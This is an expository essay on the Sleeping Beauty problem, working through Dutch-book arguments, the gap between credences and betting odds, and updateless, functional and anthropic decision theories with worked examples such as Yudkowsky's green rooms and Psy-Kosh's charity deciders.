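On Sunday, a bookie sells her a ticket that costs 15 and pays 30 if the coin lands tails. Then, every time she wakes, he sells her a ticket that costs 10 and pays 20 if it landed heads. If her credence in heads is 1/2 throughout, each ticket looks exactly fair, and a tiny discount is enough to make her want it. Her net results are:

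| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's ticket | −15 | +15 |
| Monday's ticket | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday's ticket | none | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

The bookie must know no more than Beauty does, since a bookie with inside information can take money from anyone. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, repeats Hitchcock's example of an unfair book against thirders. On Sunday, Beauty pays 15 for a ticket that pays 30 on heads, and on Monday she pays 20 for one that pays 30 on tails. She loses 5 either way, but only if the bookie stays away on Tuesday. If he sells her Monday's ticket again on Tuesday, she ends up 5 ahead after tails. And if she knows that he only comes on Mondays, she can infer from his visit that it is Monday, so her credence in tails falls to 1/2 and she refuses to pay 20. Hitchcock avoids this problem in his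 own book by having the bookie sleep, wake and forget on the same schedule as Beauty, so that he must offer the same ticket at every awakening.

Even so, a halfer loses only if she follows CDT. Frank Arntzenius had already observed in 2002 that a halfer who follows EDT values such bets differently. She counts two losses after tails, so the ticket is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5 to her. She refuses it and is left with only the fair bet from Sunday.

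The argument also relies on Beauty adding up her gains and losses across awakenings. Suppose that when she wakes, she cares about Sunday's ticket and the one in front of her, but not about any ticket she buys at the other awakening. After tails she then counts herself 5 ahead, so by her own standards she isn't guaranteed a loss. Armstrong objects that Hitchcock's argument takes for granted how much the different Beauties value each other and that they act as if they were one person. He thinks amnesia makes both assumptions questionable.

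Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, had their own worries about Hitchcock's argument and built a different Dutch book for the same conclusion. Their bookie tells Beauty that it is Monday before he offers the later bet. A halfer who agrees with Lewis now has a credence of 2/3 in heads. If she paid 50p on Sunday for a ticket that pays £1 if the coin lands tails, and now pays 66p for one that pays £1 if it lands heads, she has spent £1.16 to receive £1. The Dutch book works whether she follows CDT or EDT, because she makes the later bet at only one awakening. But a double-halfer and a thirder would both refuse to pay 66p, since each has a credence of 1/2 in heads by then. We therefore can't tell from this bet which of the two she was before she learned the day.

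### When should bets match credences?

Bradley and Leitgeb accept that Beauty must bet as if her credence in heads were 1/3, but deny that this is any reason for her credence to be 1/3. They look for simpler cases in which someone should clearly bet at odds that differ from her credence.

In one example, a fair coin has been tossed and a bookie offers you a bet on heads. If the coin landed tails, the money is real. If it landed heads, both your money and the bookie's are forged, though neither of you can tell. You should refuse the bet at any odds, because you can lose real money but only win fake money. Yet your credence in heads should be 1/2, since you would have had the same experience either way.

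Their other case is closer to Beauty's. If the coin lands tails, you get two real offers to bet on heads, one after the other. If it lands heads, you get one real offer and hallucinate another, and you can't tell which is which. Each offer you experience is therefore equally likely to be either of the two after tails, the real one after heads or the hallucination. At even odds with a stake of *s*, accepting is worth

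$$\tfrac14(-s)+\tfrac14(-s)+\tfrac14(s)+\tfrac14(0) = -\tfrac14 s$$

You should accept only if heads pays at least 2*s*, just as if your credence in heads were 1/3. Bradley and Leitgeb then replace the hallucination with dreamless sleep, add amnesia, and arrive at the Sleeping Beauty problem. They propose that the rule of betting in line with one's credences fails when the size or existence of a bet depends on the event it is about and the bettor can't tell.

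The hallucination example shows that betting odds and credences can differ, even for someone who follows CDT, but it is less clear that it shows anything about Beauty's credence. In that example, you have two experiences of an offer however the coin lands, so a thirder would also give heads 1/2. Replacing the hallucination with sleep removes one of the experiences after heads, and thirders think the credence depends on the number of experiences.

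The sum also changes if a halfer in Beauty's position values only the bet in front of her. At even odds she gets ½*s* − ¼*s* − ¼*s* = 0, which gives her no reason to refuse. Bradley and Leitgeb get a negative figure by adding the expected value of Monday's bet, which is zero, to that of Tuesday's bet, which is negative. That is the total for both awakenings, so their halfer has in effect reasoned as a follower of EDT would, or chosen a policy.

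Draper and Pust found the criticism of Hitchcock unconvincing. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, an online essay, rejects the idea that Beauty's credences and betting odds differ, but holds that a halfer who is open to a Dutch book need not be irrational.

### Briggs's bets against thirders

R. A. Briggs made the role of decision theory explicit in 2010, with a Dutch book against thirders who follow EDT. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) restates the bets, which are given here without their small sweeteners. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails. At every awakening, she takes a bet that loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails. After heads, her total is 15 − 20 = −5. After tails, it is −15 + 5 + 5 = −5.

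A thirder who follows EDT values the waking bet at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10 = 0, so she takes it if offered any extra payment, however small. The bet is equivalent to paying 20 for a ticket that pays 25 on tails, which is Armstrong's coupon at a price of exactly 4/5. A thirder who follows CDT counts only one win of 5 after tails, so she values the bet at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 5, or about −3.33, and turns it down.

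Briggs also proved that two kinds of Beauty are safe from Dutch books in the standard experiment, namely thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT. Suppose a bet pays *X*(*w*) at each awakening in world *w*, and let *P*(*w*) be the world probability and *n*(*w*) the number of awakenings. Both kinds of Beauty accept the bet when

$$\sum_w P(w)\,n(w)\,X(w) > 0$$

The factor *n*(*w*) appears in the thirder's formula because she gives more credence to worlds with more awakenings, and in the halfer's because she expects to make the same bet *n*(*w*) times. They make the same choices, so a bookie who could exploit one could also exploit the other, but Briggs showed that a bookie can exploit neither.

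Hitchcock's bets therefore rule out the pairing of credence and decision theory on which Beauty would pay only 1/2 for the coupon, and Briggs's bets rule out the one on which she would pay 4/5. She would pay 2/3 on both of the remaining pairings, but her credence in heads is 1/3 on one and 1/2 on the other. So Beauty can use Dutch books to settle on a credence only after she has chosen a decision theory.

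Briggs's result also assumes that Beauty values a pound at any awakening as much as a pound at this one. A thirder who follows EDT but doesn't care about her winnings at the other awakening values the waking bet at −3.33, like the follower of CDT, and the Dutch book fails. DiGiovanni points to this dependence on altruism while arguing that Beauty's beliefs need no support from betting.

### Conitzer's bets against EDT

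A halfer who follows EDT and a thirder who follows CDT do not bet alike in every case. Conitzer noticed that Briggs's proof assumes Beauty has the same information every time she wakes, and built a Dutch book for a case where she doesn't.

In his version, Beauty wakes on both days and forgets Monday's awakening as usual. A fair coin determines whether her room on Monday is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether her room on Tuesday is gray or the opposite of Monday's color. The four combinations are equally likely.

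Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. It may be Monday with a gray room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room. Each possibility has credence 1/3. Conitzer argues that halfers and thirders should agree about this, because Beauty always wakes twice and each of the three possible worlds contains exactly one awakening in a white room.

Before the experiment, the bookie sells her a ticket that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin comes up gray. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he sells her one that costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin came up "opposite". He never sells her a ticket in a gray room.

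| | Second coin gray | Second coin opposite |
|---|---|---|
| First ticket | +22 | −20 |
| Tickets bought on waking | −24 | +9 and +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

The first ticket is a good buy for anyone, since it returns 21 on average. In the white room, a follower of CDT values the waking ticket at 2/3 × 33 − 24 = −2 and refuses. A follower of EDT reasons that the color of the walls makes no difference to the kind of decision she faces. If she buys in the white room, she would surely buy in a black one too. So she expects to gain 18 from two tickets if the second coin came up "opposite", and to lose 24 on one if it came up gray:

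$$\tfrac23\times 18-\tfrac13\times 24 = 4$$

She buys, and by the same reasoning she buys in the black room. Yet the policy of buying in both rooms, calculated on Sunday, has an expected value of ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3.

Conitzer explains the mistake as a biased selection of cases. When the bettor sees white walls, she can rule out the world in which she wakes in a black room on Monday and a gray one on Tuesday, which is the only world where buying in a black room would lose money. She still counts the profits of buying in a black room, but no longer counts the losses. In the original experiment, a thirder who follows CDT would say that the EDT halfer makes two errors that happen to cancel, because her credence is wrong and she counts her winnings twice. Here her credence contains no error to cancel the double counting.

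Beauty could escape the Dutch book by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about what she would do in a black one. Conitzer finds this hard to accept. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we become more confident that she would be kind to someone on her right, unless we have some reason to think the side matters. We could even tell Beauty that a brain examination has shown that the color of the room does not affect her decisions. The Dutch book also still works if she is only 99% sure that she would choose the same way in both rooms.

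This again assumes that she cares about both awakenings. If she cared only about the ticket in front of her, it would be worth 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and she would refuse it. Conitzer makes the assumption explicit in another version, which has no amnesia. Two psychological twins, one who wakes only in white rooms and one who wakes only in black, bet from a joint account that both want to maximize. If they follow EDT, the account is certain to lose money. Conitzer concedes that a sure loss for two people is weaker evidence of irrationality than a sure loss for one. Rational players of the Prisoner's Dilemma can also both do worse than they needed to, but unlike the twins, they have different goals.

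### Does this mean there is no probability?

Armstrong thinks the trouble with betting arguments supports the larger conclusion that probability is the wrong tool for these situations. The best practical reason for insisting that a rational agent has credences is that without coherent ones she can lose money for nothing. The best theoretical reason is Cox's theorem, by which any measure of plausibility that meets certain consistency conditions must follow the rules of probability. Neither gives Beauty a reason to prefer SIA to SSA. Armstrong stresses that the arguments for having credences no longer apply here, which is a bigger problem than betting odds differing from credences.

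Even if we settle the dispute about decision theory, as Conitzer hopes we will, the credence that the arguments select still depends on how much Beauty cares about her other awakenings. If Conitzer's bets are a good reason to reject EDT, then she should follow CDT, and Hitchcock's bets leave her with a credence of 1/3. But Armstrong can answer that the bets test her credence, her decision theory and her values all at once.

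A more serious difficulty is that Dutch books don't determine a credence in ordinary cases either. Ann can avoid a Dutch book whether she is 30% or 60% confident of rain, and nobody infers from this that she has no credence in rain. Beauty's case is unusual because we can't read her credence from the price she pays, but this might only mean that we need more evidence. The price depends on both her credence and her decision theory, and one measurement can't determine both. Conitzer's experiment could provide a second measurement, because halfers and thirders have the same credences in it. If Beauty takes his waking bet, she probably follows EDT, and if she also pays up to 2/3 for Armstrong's coupon, she is a halfer. If she refuses the bet and pays up to 2/3 for the coupon, she looks like a thirder who follows CDT.

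This test assumes that she makes every decision by the same method and that the method uses credences. A Beauty who chooses her policy on Sunday would also pay up to 2/3 for the coupon, and she would refuse Conitzer's waking bet because, with fair coins, always buying that bet loses 3 on average. She needs no credence about the day to do either, so her choices would match those of a thirder who follows CDT.

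Whether she might still have such a credence depends on what a credence is. If it is only a pattern of betting, and she chooses all her bets by policy, then "her credence that it is Monday" seems to refer to nothing, and Armstrong's conclusion is reasonable. But on the weaker view that Bradley and Leitgeb rely on, a credence is a state of mind that normally guides bets but sometimes shouldn't. Beauty could then be two-thirds confident that it is Monday without ever using that number to choose anything, so her bets could show that she doesn't need the credence but not that she lacks it.

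## Choosing a policy instead of updating on being awake

Without a credence about the day, Beauty can still decide how to bet by comparing policies using Sunday's odds, as in the coupon example. The same method gives less comfortable answers in other cases, so it helps to see exactly which probabilities it uses.

### The calculation step by step

1. List the possible worlds and the ordinary probability of each. For Beauty, these are heads and tails, at 1/2 each.
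2. List the policies. If someone offers Beauty the coupon at every awakening, she can either always buy it or never buy it.
3. For each policy, work out what happens in each world if every awakening or copy follows it.
4. Give each result a utility, a number for how good it is by the agent's own standards. Multiply each utility by the probability of its world, add up the products for each policy, and choose the policy with the highest total.

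Simple updateless decision theory (SUDT) is a toy theory that puts these steps into symbols. Let *W* be the set of worlds and *P*(*w*) the probability of world *w*. A situation is everything the agent can see and remember at the moment of choice, and a policy *π* assigns an action to every situation. Write *o*(*w*, *π*) for the outcome in world *w* if the agent follows *π*, and *u* for the utility of an outcome. A follower of SUDT chooses the policy

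$$\pi^{*}=\operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi}\ \sum_{w\in W}P(w)\,u\big(o(w,\pi)\big)$$

where "argmax" means the policy that makes the sum largest.

The sum runs over worlds and uses only the probabilities of those worlds. It doesn't include the probability that today is Monday, or that the agent is the second copy. Beauty's Monday and Tuesday awakenings count as a single situation. The number of awakenings still matters because it affects the outcome. After tails, a Beauty who always buys ends up with two coupons.

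The formula assumes that the list of worlds does not depend on what the agent does. If the researchers toss an extra coin only when Beauty buys, each "world" has to include how that coin would land if tossed.

SUDT simplifies a more general theory, updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. SUDT takes the function *o*(*w*, *π*) as given, while a follower of UDT has to work out what would follow from each policy. That includes identifying which other processes would produce the same answers as she does, and there is no complete account of how to do this.

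### Yudkowsky's green rooms

In 2009 Yudkowsky described a case in which the best plan is the opposite of the choice that later looks best. A coin flip determines how many copies of you wake up in rooms of each color. After heads, 18 copies wake up in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. After tails, 2 wake up in green rooms and 18 in red. (Yudkowsky used a binary digit of pi that nobody present knows, but a fair coin gives the same figures.) The experimenter asks every copy in a green room to say yes or no. If they all say yes, he gives $1 to each copy in a green room and takes $3 from each copy in a red room. Otherwise, he does nothing.

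Assume that you care equally about all the copies' money.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in green rooms | 18 | 2 |
| Copies in red rooms | 2 | 18 |
| Total if everyone in a green room says yes | 18 − 6 = +$12 | 2 − 54 = −$52 |

Before the experiment, the policy of saying yes has an expected value of ½ × $12 − ½ × $52 = −$20. Saying no is worth $0, so you should plan to say no.

Then you wake up in a green room. After heads, 18 of the 20 copies see green, and after tails only 2 do, so you become 90% confident of heads. The expected total if everyone in a green room says yes is now

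$$0.9\times 12-0.1\times 52=+\$5.60$$

You say yes. The other copies in green rooms have the same thought, and together you carry out the plan you rejected in advance. You could have predicted this beforehand and would have paid up to $20 to prevent it.

SSA and SIA both give 90% here, because there are 20 copies however the coin lands. For SSA, this requires a reference class that includes the copies in red rooms. If it includes only those who see green, the answer stays at 50%. A halfer and a thirder could therefore agree on every credence and still face the reversal.

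The conflict also remains when the gains of many copies aren't added up. In another version, you and your copies care only about the number of paperclips in the world. If everyone in a green room says yes, the experimenter makes one paperclip after heads and destroys three after tails. The plan is worth ½ × 1 − ½ × 3 = −1 paperclip in advance, but someone who has updated on seeing green values it at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6.

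### Why linking the decisions is not enough

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with identical twins, both twins do better if each recognizes that his brother will choose as he does. The same insight doesn't change the result in the green rooms, because the calculation that gave +$5.60 already includes it. The totals of +$12 and −$52 occur only if everyone in a green room says yes, so the person who used them was already treating her answer as everyone's.

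A follower of CDT who updates to 90% does not link the decisions, so she has to guess what the others will say. If she expects them all to say yes, her own yes is worth $5.60 more than a no, and she says yes. If she expects one of them to say no, her answer changes nothing. CDT therefore allows the bad result but does not force it. An agent who updates and links the decisions cannot avoid it, because she says yes whatever she expected beforehand.

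She can avoid this problem by not updating. If she keeps the probability of heads at 1/2 and still treats her answer as everyone's, she calculates −$20 for saying yes, so she says no, as she planned. A follower of SUDT reasons this way.

Bostrom suggested a different escape to Yudkowsky, which is to keep the 90% and divide the responsibility. After heads, 18 copies bring about the result together, so each claims 1/18 of it. After tails, each of the two claims half:

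$$0.9\times\frac{12}{18}-0.1\times\frac{52}{2}=0.6-2.6=-\$2$$

The answer is no again. The figure is exactly a tenth of −$20, and this is no coincidence. Let *n*(*w*) be the number of deciders in world *w*, all in the same situation, and let *U*(*w*) be the total result there if they say yes. Updating multiplies the weight of each world by *n*(*w*), and dividing responsibility divides its result by *n*(*w*):

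$$\sum_w \frac{P(w)\,n(w)}{N}\cdot\frac{U(w)}{n(w)}=\frac1N\sum_w P(w)\,U(w),\qquad N=\sum_w P(w)\,n(w)$$

Here *N* is ½ × 18 + ½ × 2 = 10. The two adjustments cancel, leaving the policy's value scaled down. The same cancellation is why a thirder who follows EDT pays the right price for Armstrong's coupon if she credits herself with only half of the joint winnings.

Yudkowsky disliked the proposal, and it is hard to see why a copy's share of responsibility should be 1/18 when any one of the 18 could have stopped the payment by saying no. The fraction makes more sense if the experimenter instead picks one copy in a green room at random and does whatever that copy answered. Your answer then has a 1/18 chance of counting after heads and a 1/2 chance after tails. A follower of CDT who is 90% confident of heads gets −$2 from an ordinary expected value calculation, without needing a principle about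 responsibility. Under the unanimity rule, dividing responsibility looks more like a correction chosen because it works.

Neither escape shows that 90% was the wrong credence. DiGiovanni argues in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* that SIA, and SSA with the largest reference class, have independent support as views about what to believe, and that getting bad results when combined with EDT is no objection to them. DiGiovanni has some sympathy for SSA with the smallest reference class, which leaves the credence at 50% in the green rooms, but the case for that view would have to rest on something other than the expected $20 loss.

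### The same reversal without copies

A reader who used the name Psy-Kosh noticed that the copies in Yudkowsky's story are unnecessary. In Psy-Kosh's version, 20 different people discuss strategy for as long as they like. Each then draws a marble, without putting it back, from a bucket that holds either 18 green and 2 red marbles or 2 green and 18 red. Those who draw green marbles answer the experimenter's question, and the payments are as before. Anyone who draws green should be 90% confident that most of the marbles were green, and nobody has any doubt about who or when they are.

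The version that became standard is simpler still. Ten people want to raise money for charity. The experimenter puts them in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. After heads, he picks one of them at random to be a "decider", and after tails he picks nine. He tells each person only their own status, and every decider answers "yea" or "nay". If the deciders disagree, he donates nothing. Otherwise he donates as follows:

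| Deciders' answer | Heads, one decider | Tails, nine deciders | Average in advance | Average for someone told she is a decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yea | $100 | $1,000 | $550 | $910 |
| Nay | $700 | $700 | $700 | $700 |

The group should plan to answer "nay". But each member had a 1/10 chance of becoming a decider after heads and a 9/10 chance after tails. A decider is therefore 90% confident of tails, and "yea" seems to be worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910.

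A correct update can lead to a worse decision here because only the deciders' guesses determine what the group does. Suppose everyone guesses the coin from their own status, with deciders guessing tails and the rest guessing heads. After tails, the nine deciders are right and the other person is wrong. After heads, the nine people who are not deciders are right and the only decider is wrong. Nine people out of ten therefore guess correctly on every toss, but the deciders always guess tails, so the group's decision is right on only half of the tosses. A decider's 90% accurately measures how often she personally is right, but not how often the group's answer suits the coin.

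Saying "yea" may not be a mistake for an individual decider, however. If you know that all the other deciders will say "yea", then "yea" is worth $910 to you and "nay" only 0.1 × 700 = $70, because after tails the deciders would disagree and raise nothing. If you know that the others will say "nay", then "nay" is worth $700 and "yea" only 0.1 × 100 = $10. Both patterns are stable once people expect them, but groups that settle on "yea" raise $150 less on average. Ten people who meet beforehand can agree on "nay". Without a meeting, each has to assume that the others will reason as she does, which is a safer assumption about exact copies than about ten strangers.

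Yudkowsky originally took the reversal as a reason not to update on anthropic evidence. Psy-Kosh's version weakens that argument because the same reversal occurs with an ordinary probability that everyone accepts. If the reversal discredits the 90% in the green rooms, it should also discredit the 90% of someone holding a green marble, which hardly anyone would give up. The reversal also can't show that self-locating probabilities are undefined. The policy calculation is useful to someone who thinks they are undefined because it gives an answer without them, but in Psy-Kosh's version it differs from the obvious calculation even though the probability is well defined.

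### What a follower of FDT does with an observation

Functional decision theory is the best-known theory that links an agent's decisions to those of her copies. This link alone is not enough to choose correctly in the green rooms problem, so we also need to know whether the theory's followers update their probabilities when they see a green wall.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, define it by the formula

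$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V\mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\big)$$

Here *P* is the agent's probability distribution, *x* is her observation, *a* is an action and *V* is the resulting utility. *G* is a graph of which things depend on which. The underlined expression is a variable in her model of the world that stands for the output of her decision function when she observes *x*. The "do" instruction means she sets this output to *a* and recomputes everything that depends on it according to *G*, leaving the rest unchanged. This changes her own action, the action of any copy who runs the same function on the same observation, and the forecast of anyone who predicted her accurately.

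The corresponding formula for CDT is

$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x)=\operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V\mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{ACT}=a),\ \mathrm{OBS}=x\big)$$

A follower of CDT sets only her own physical act and conditions on what she has seen, so she discards every world in which she would not have seen it. In the FDT formula, *x* only identifies which output to set, so a follower of FDT does not discard any worlds.

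Yudkowsky and Soares show the effect of this in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Box A contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both boxes are full. An agent who conditions on this compares $1,000,000 for taking only box B with $1,001,000 for taking both, and takes both.

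A follower of FDT compares two possible outputs of "what I do when I see two full boxes". Suppose she would take both boxes if she found box B empty. Then her sums are

$$\text{box B only: } 0.99\times 1{,}000{,}000+0.01\times 1{,}000=\$990{,}010$$

$$\text{both boxes: } 0.01\times 1{,}001{,}000+0.99\times 1{,}000=\$11{,}000$$

She takes only box B. Each sum includes a case in which box B is empty, although she can see that it is full. At one point Yudkowsky and Soares condition the expectation on "OBS = full", but the calculation that follows still includes the empty-box case, and they state that their agent does not respond to observations by conditioning.

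The same procedure works in the green rooms. On seeing green, a follower of FDT asks what would happen if her function returned yes for that observation. The coin does not depend on her function, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. The expected value of yes is then −$20, so she says no. She avoids the reversal because she links the decisions and does not condition on seeing green. An agent who linked the decisions but still conditioned would calculate +$5.60 again.

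An agent following this form of FDT chooses one action for the observation at hand, while an agent following UDT chooses a whole policy. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in footnotes that their preferred version of FDT also selects policies, and that as far as they can tell the difference matters only in dilemmas with several agents. They also represent the links between decisions in the graph *G*, and acknowledge that nobody has a general method for finding this graph. In UDT, the same problem arises in the agent's own reasoning about what each policy would lead to.

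Not updating on what you observe can have much stranger results than in the green rooms. In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, a predictor tells you how a coin landed and asks you to give something up for the sake of what would have happened if it had landed the other way. In one version, the coin had only a 1/1000 chance of heads, and she truthfully tells you it landed heads. If you now choose option H, she will do something wonderful for the world, and if you choose option T, she will destroy it. Before the toss, she predicted what you would choose if told the coin had landed heads. On tails, she would have done the wonderful thing if she had predicted T, and destroyed the world if she had predicted H. Judged before the toss, a policy of choosing H gives the good outcome a probability of 1/1000, and a policy of choosing T gives it 999/1000. A follower of SUDT therefore chooses T,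 even knowing that the coin landed heads and that this choice will destroy the world.

Another case falls between this one and Psy-Kosh's. The predictor questions a million people after heads but only one, chosen at random, after tails, and the good outcome requires every answer to match the coin. Anyone she questions should think heads about a thousand times as likely as tails, but the best policy is still for everyone to answer T. Someone who accepts the policy view in the case of the ten deciders, where the probability is 90%, has to explain why she would abandon it when the probability is 99.9% or 100%.

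Critics can reply that certainty makes a difference. A decider in Psy-Kosh's game still thinks that the coin may have landed heads, so her "nay" may do some good. In the mugging, choosing T does good only in a world that the agent knows is not hers. Before the toss, nearly everyone would want to be the kind of person who chooses T. Defenders and critics of updateless theories disagree about whether this is a reason to choose T afterward, and the green-room calculation doesn't resolve this disagreement.

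### Conitzer's two coins

So far the agents have had to choose between a sound update and a sound plan. The policy calculation can also show that an update was never sound, as in Conitzer's *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (2016).

On Sunday, the researchers toss two fair coins. They wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. On Monday they show her the first coin, and on Tuesday the second. She can't tell the coins apart, so she can't work out the day from the one she sees. She wakes and sees heads. How confident should she be that the two coins match?

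The obvious answer is 1/2, because one fair coin gives no information about another. (The coins have to be fair. If each had a 2/3 chance of heads, seeing tails would be evidence that they differ.) The halfer rule gives a different answer. Someone who follows it updates her beliefs about the world only on evidence about the world, and ignores evidence about where she is in it. When she sees heads, all she learns about the world is that at least one coin landed heads. This rules out tails–tails and leaves heads–heads, heads–tails and tails–heads with a credence of 1/3 each. The coins match only in heads–heads, so her credence in a match falls to 1/3.

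It would also have fallen to 1/3 if she had seen tails. Therefore, she knows on Sunday that her credence in a match will drop from 1/2 to 1/3 whatever she sees. Elga's explanation for the thirder's predictable change doesn't apply here, because she wakes twice however the coins land.

Not every halfer follows the rule. One who reasons as Lewis did can start with eight possible awakenings, two in each of the four worlds, and give each a credence of 1/8. Beauty sees heads in four of them, and two of those four are in the world where both coins landed heads, so her credence in a match stays at 1/2. Double-halfers will find the rule harder to reject, because it is a natural way to justify their answers to the original puzzle. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, then under the rule her credence in heads stays at 1/2, since every world contains a Monday awakening.

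A policy calculation gives the odds at which she should bet. Suppose that at every awakening someone offers her a ticket that costs *x* pounds and pays £1 if the coins match, and that she wants to maximize her total winnings. She can choose whether to buy when she sees heads and whether to buy when she sees tails, so there are four policies. Buying only on tails has the same value as buying only on heads, and never buying is worth nothing.

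| World (probability 1/4 each) | Buy only on seeing heads | Always buy |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 2(1 − *x*) | 2(1 − *x*) |
| Heads, tails | −*x* | −2*x* |
| Tails, heads | −*x* | −2*x* |
| Tails, tails | 0 | 2(1 − *x*) |
| Expected total | 1/2 − *x* | 1 − 2*x* |

She should buy at any price below 50p, which means betting at even odds. A follower of CDT who uses the halfer rule stops buying at 33p, so she refuses a 40p ticket and misses an average gain of 20p per experiment.

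With EDT, she reaches the right price only if she draws the right conclusions from her own purchase. Suppose she sees heads and treats buying as evidence that she buys whenever she sees heads, but not as evidence of what she does when she sees tails. She then counts two wins if both coins landed heads and one loss in each of the other two worlds, so she correctly pays up to 50p. If she thinks she would also buy on seeing tails, she counts two losses in each of those worlds, and her limit falls back to 33p. The policy calculation avoids this problem because buying on heads adds 1/2 − *x* to her expected total whatever she does on tails.

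That convenient separation disappears if we change the terms slightly. Suppose the researchers sell her at most one ticket per experiment, so that asking for a second one has no effect. Always buying is now worth 1/2 − *x*, because she always gets one ticket and the coins match half the time. Buying only on heads is worth

$$\tfrac14(1-x)-\tfrac14x-\tfrac14x=\tfrac14(1-3x)$$

At 40p, always buying gains 10p on average, and buying on only one of the two faces loses 5p, so it matters whether Beauty chooses between actions or between whole policies. Suppose she follows FDT, using the formula as printed, and sees heads. If she expects that she would refuse on seeing tails, she compares −5p with nothing and refuses. If she expects that she would buy on seeing tails, she compares +10p with −5p and buys. Either expectation would turn out to be correct. A Beauty who chooses between whole policies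 compares all four values at once and always buys. The halfer rule's 1/3 is the highest price worth paying in this version, but only for a Beauty who has already decided to refuse whenever she sees tails.

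## How concern for other copies changes the right odds

To compare policies, Beauty has to put a value on every outcome. So far she has wanted to maximize her total winnings, so two winning tickets after tails were worth twice as much as one. But if she has forgotten Monday, she might care no more about Monday's winnings than about a stranger's, and two people whom a machine has just created in separate rooms might not care about each other at all.

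Armstrong designed anthropic decision theory (ADT) to take account of this. He first proposed it in 2011 and revised it in 2017, and he describes it as the anthropic version of UDT. A follower of ADT uses the world probabilities, the fact that identical copies decide alike, and her own preferences, including her attitude to the other copies. (Armstrong also extends ADT to agents who are not identical, who first have to agree on how to share their gains.)

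Identical copies can want different outcomes. Two selfish copies who each want everything for "me" disagree because "me" refers to a different copy for each. Armstrong compares them to two nationalists in different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but could end up on opposite sides of a war. Copies don't have this disagreement if they serve an impersonal cause, such as filling the world with paperclips, or if they want everyone's welfare to be as high as possible.

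### Three principles

Armstrong derives his results from three principles, which he lists from the most intuitive to the least.

**Anthropic diachronic consistency** is the principle that an agent can commit herself to a future decision, unless her future self won't remember the commitment or will have different preferences. Armstrong mentions several ways to commit, from putting money in escrow to deciding to be a consistent person. On Sunday, Beauty can therefore settle what she will do at both awakenings. On Monday she can't do the same for Tuesday, because the drug will make her forget. The principle is all she needs in the original experiment, provided she wants the same things on Sunday as she will when she wakes. It also gives the awakenings a reason to act as one person, which Armstrong found missing from Hitchcock's Dutch book.

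Someone who thinks Beauty should update on waking could accept that she can commit herself on Sunday and would be wise to do so. They could still deny that she should act as if she had committed herself when she hadn't.

Under the principle of irrelevant outside details, identical agents who face identical choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, should decide alike, however their situations came about. Armstrong needs this principle for the incubator, where nobody exists before the toss to make a commitment. He imagines that someone existed earlier, and that the machine then either copied her or didn't. She would reason as Beauty does on Sunday, so the people in the rooms should act as she would have wanted. To support the principle, he supposes that an extra drug makes Beauty forget everything before Monday, and that someone offers to restore those memories for a price. It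 seems she shouldn't pay, because the memories wouldn't help her decide.

A halfer might disagree, since Lewis's argument relies on what Beauty knew on Sunday. Someone the machine has just created might treat her own existence as evidence of tails, so the history would matter. *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, an essay by Beluga, raises a related worry that it makes little sense to ask a created person what she should have committed to when her existence depends on the coin. Beluga suggests imagining instead a benevolent creator who shares the goals of the people it makes and programs a price into them. This gives the same answers as Armstrong's method when those people have a common goal, but if each of them is selfish, the creator has no common goal to share.

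**Irrelevant inside details** is the principle that agents should make the same decisions in two situations if they know that both allow the same combinations of linked decisions and that each combination gives every agent the same utility in both. Agents therefore can't justify a decision by imagining that one copy buys while her identical twin refuses, since that can't happen. Armstrong needs this principle only for selfish agents. A selfish agent's preferences differ between awakenings, so the principle about commitments doesn't cover her. He instead finds an unselfish agent with the same linked decisions and utilities, and concludes that the selfish agent should decide as she does.

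A follower of CDT could object that this assumes EDT's view of linked decisions. Armstrong replies that even a follower of CDT would want everyone else, including her own future copies, to follow the principle, so it can be seen as a deal among selfish agents. But the twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma would also both welcome a deal to stay silent, and a twin who follows CDT would break it. The results for selfish agents are therefore less secure than the other results.

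### Adding up or averaging

At every awakening, Beauty can buy a coupon that costs *x* pounds and pays £1 after tails. If she gives all her winnings to a cause, the expected value of always buying is 1 − 3*x*/2 pounds, as before, so she should pay up to £2/3. The same is true if she wants to maximise the sum of everyone's welfare, since two people each gain after tails. Armstrong has a machine sell the coupons, because a true altruist would also care about the seller's losses. Beauty should also pay up to £2/3 if she cares equally about all her own copies and about nobody else.

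Now suppose that she counts her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people and wants their average winnings to be as high as possible. After tails, each gains 1 − *x*, so the average is also 1 − *x*. The policy of always buying is worth

$$\tfrac12(1-x)-\tfrac12x=\tfrac12-x$$

and she should pay no more than 1/2. At 60p, always buying is worth 10p per experiment to a Beauty who adds and −10p to one who averages, though they agree about the coin and about everything that will happen.

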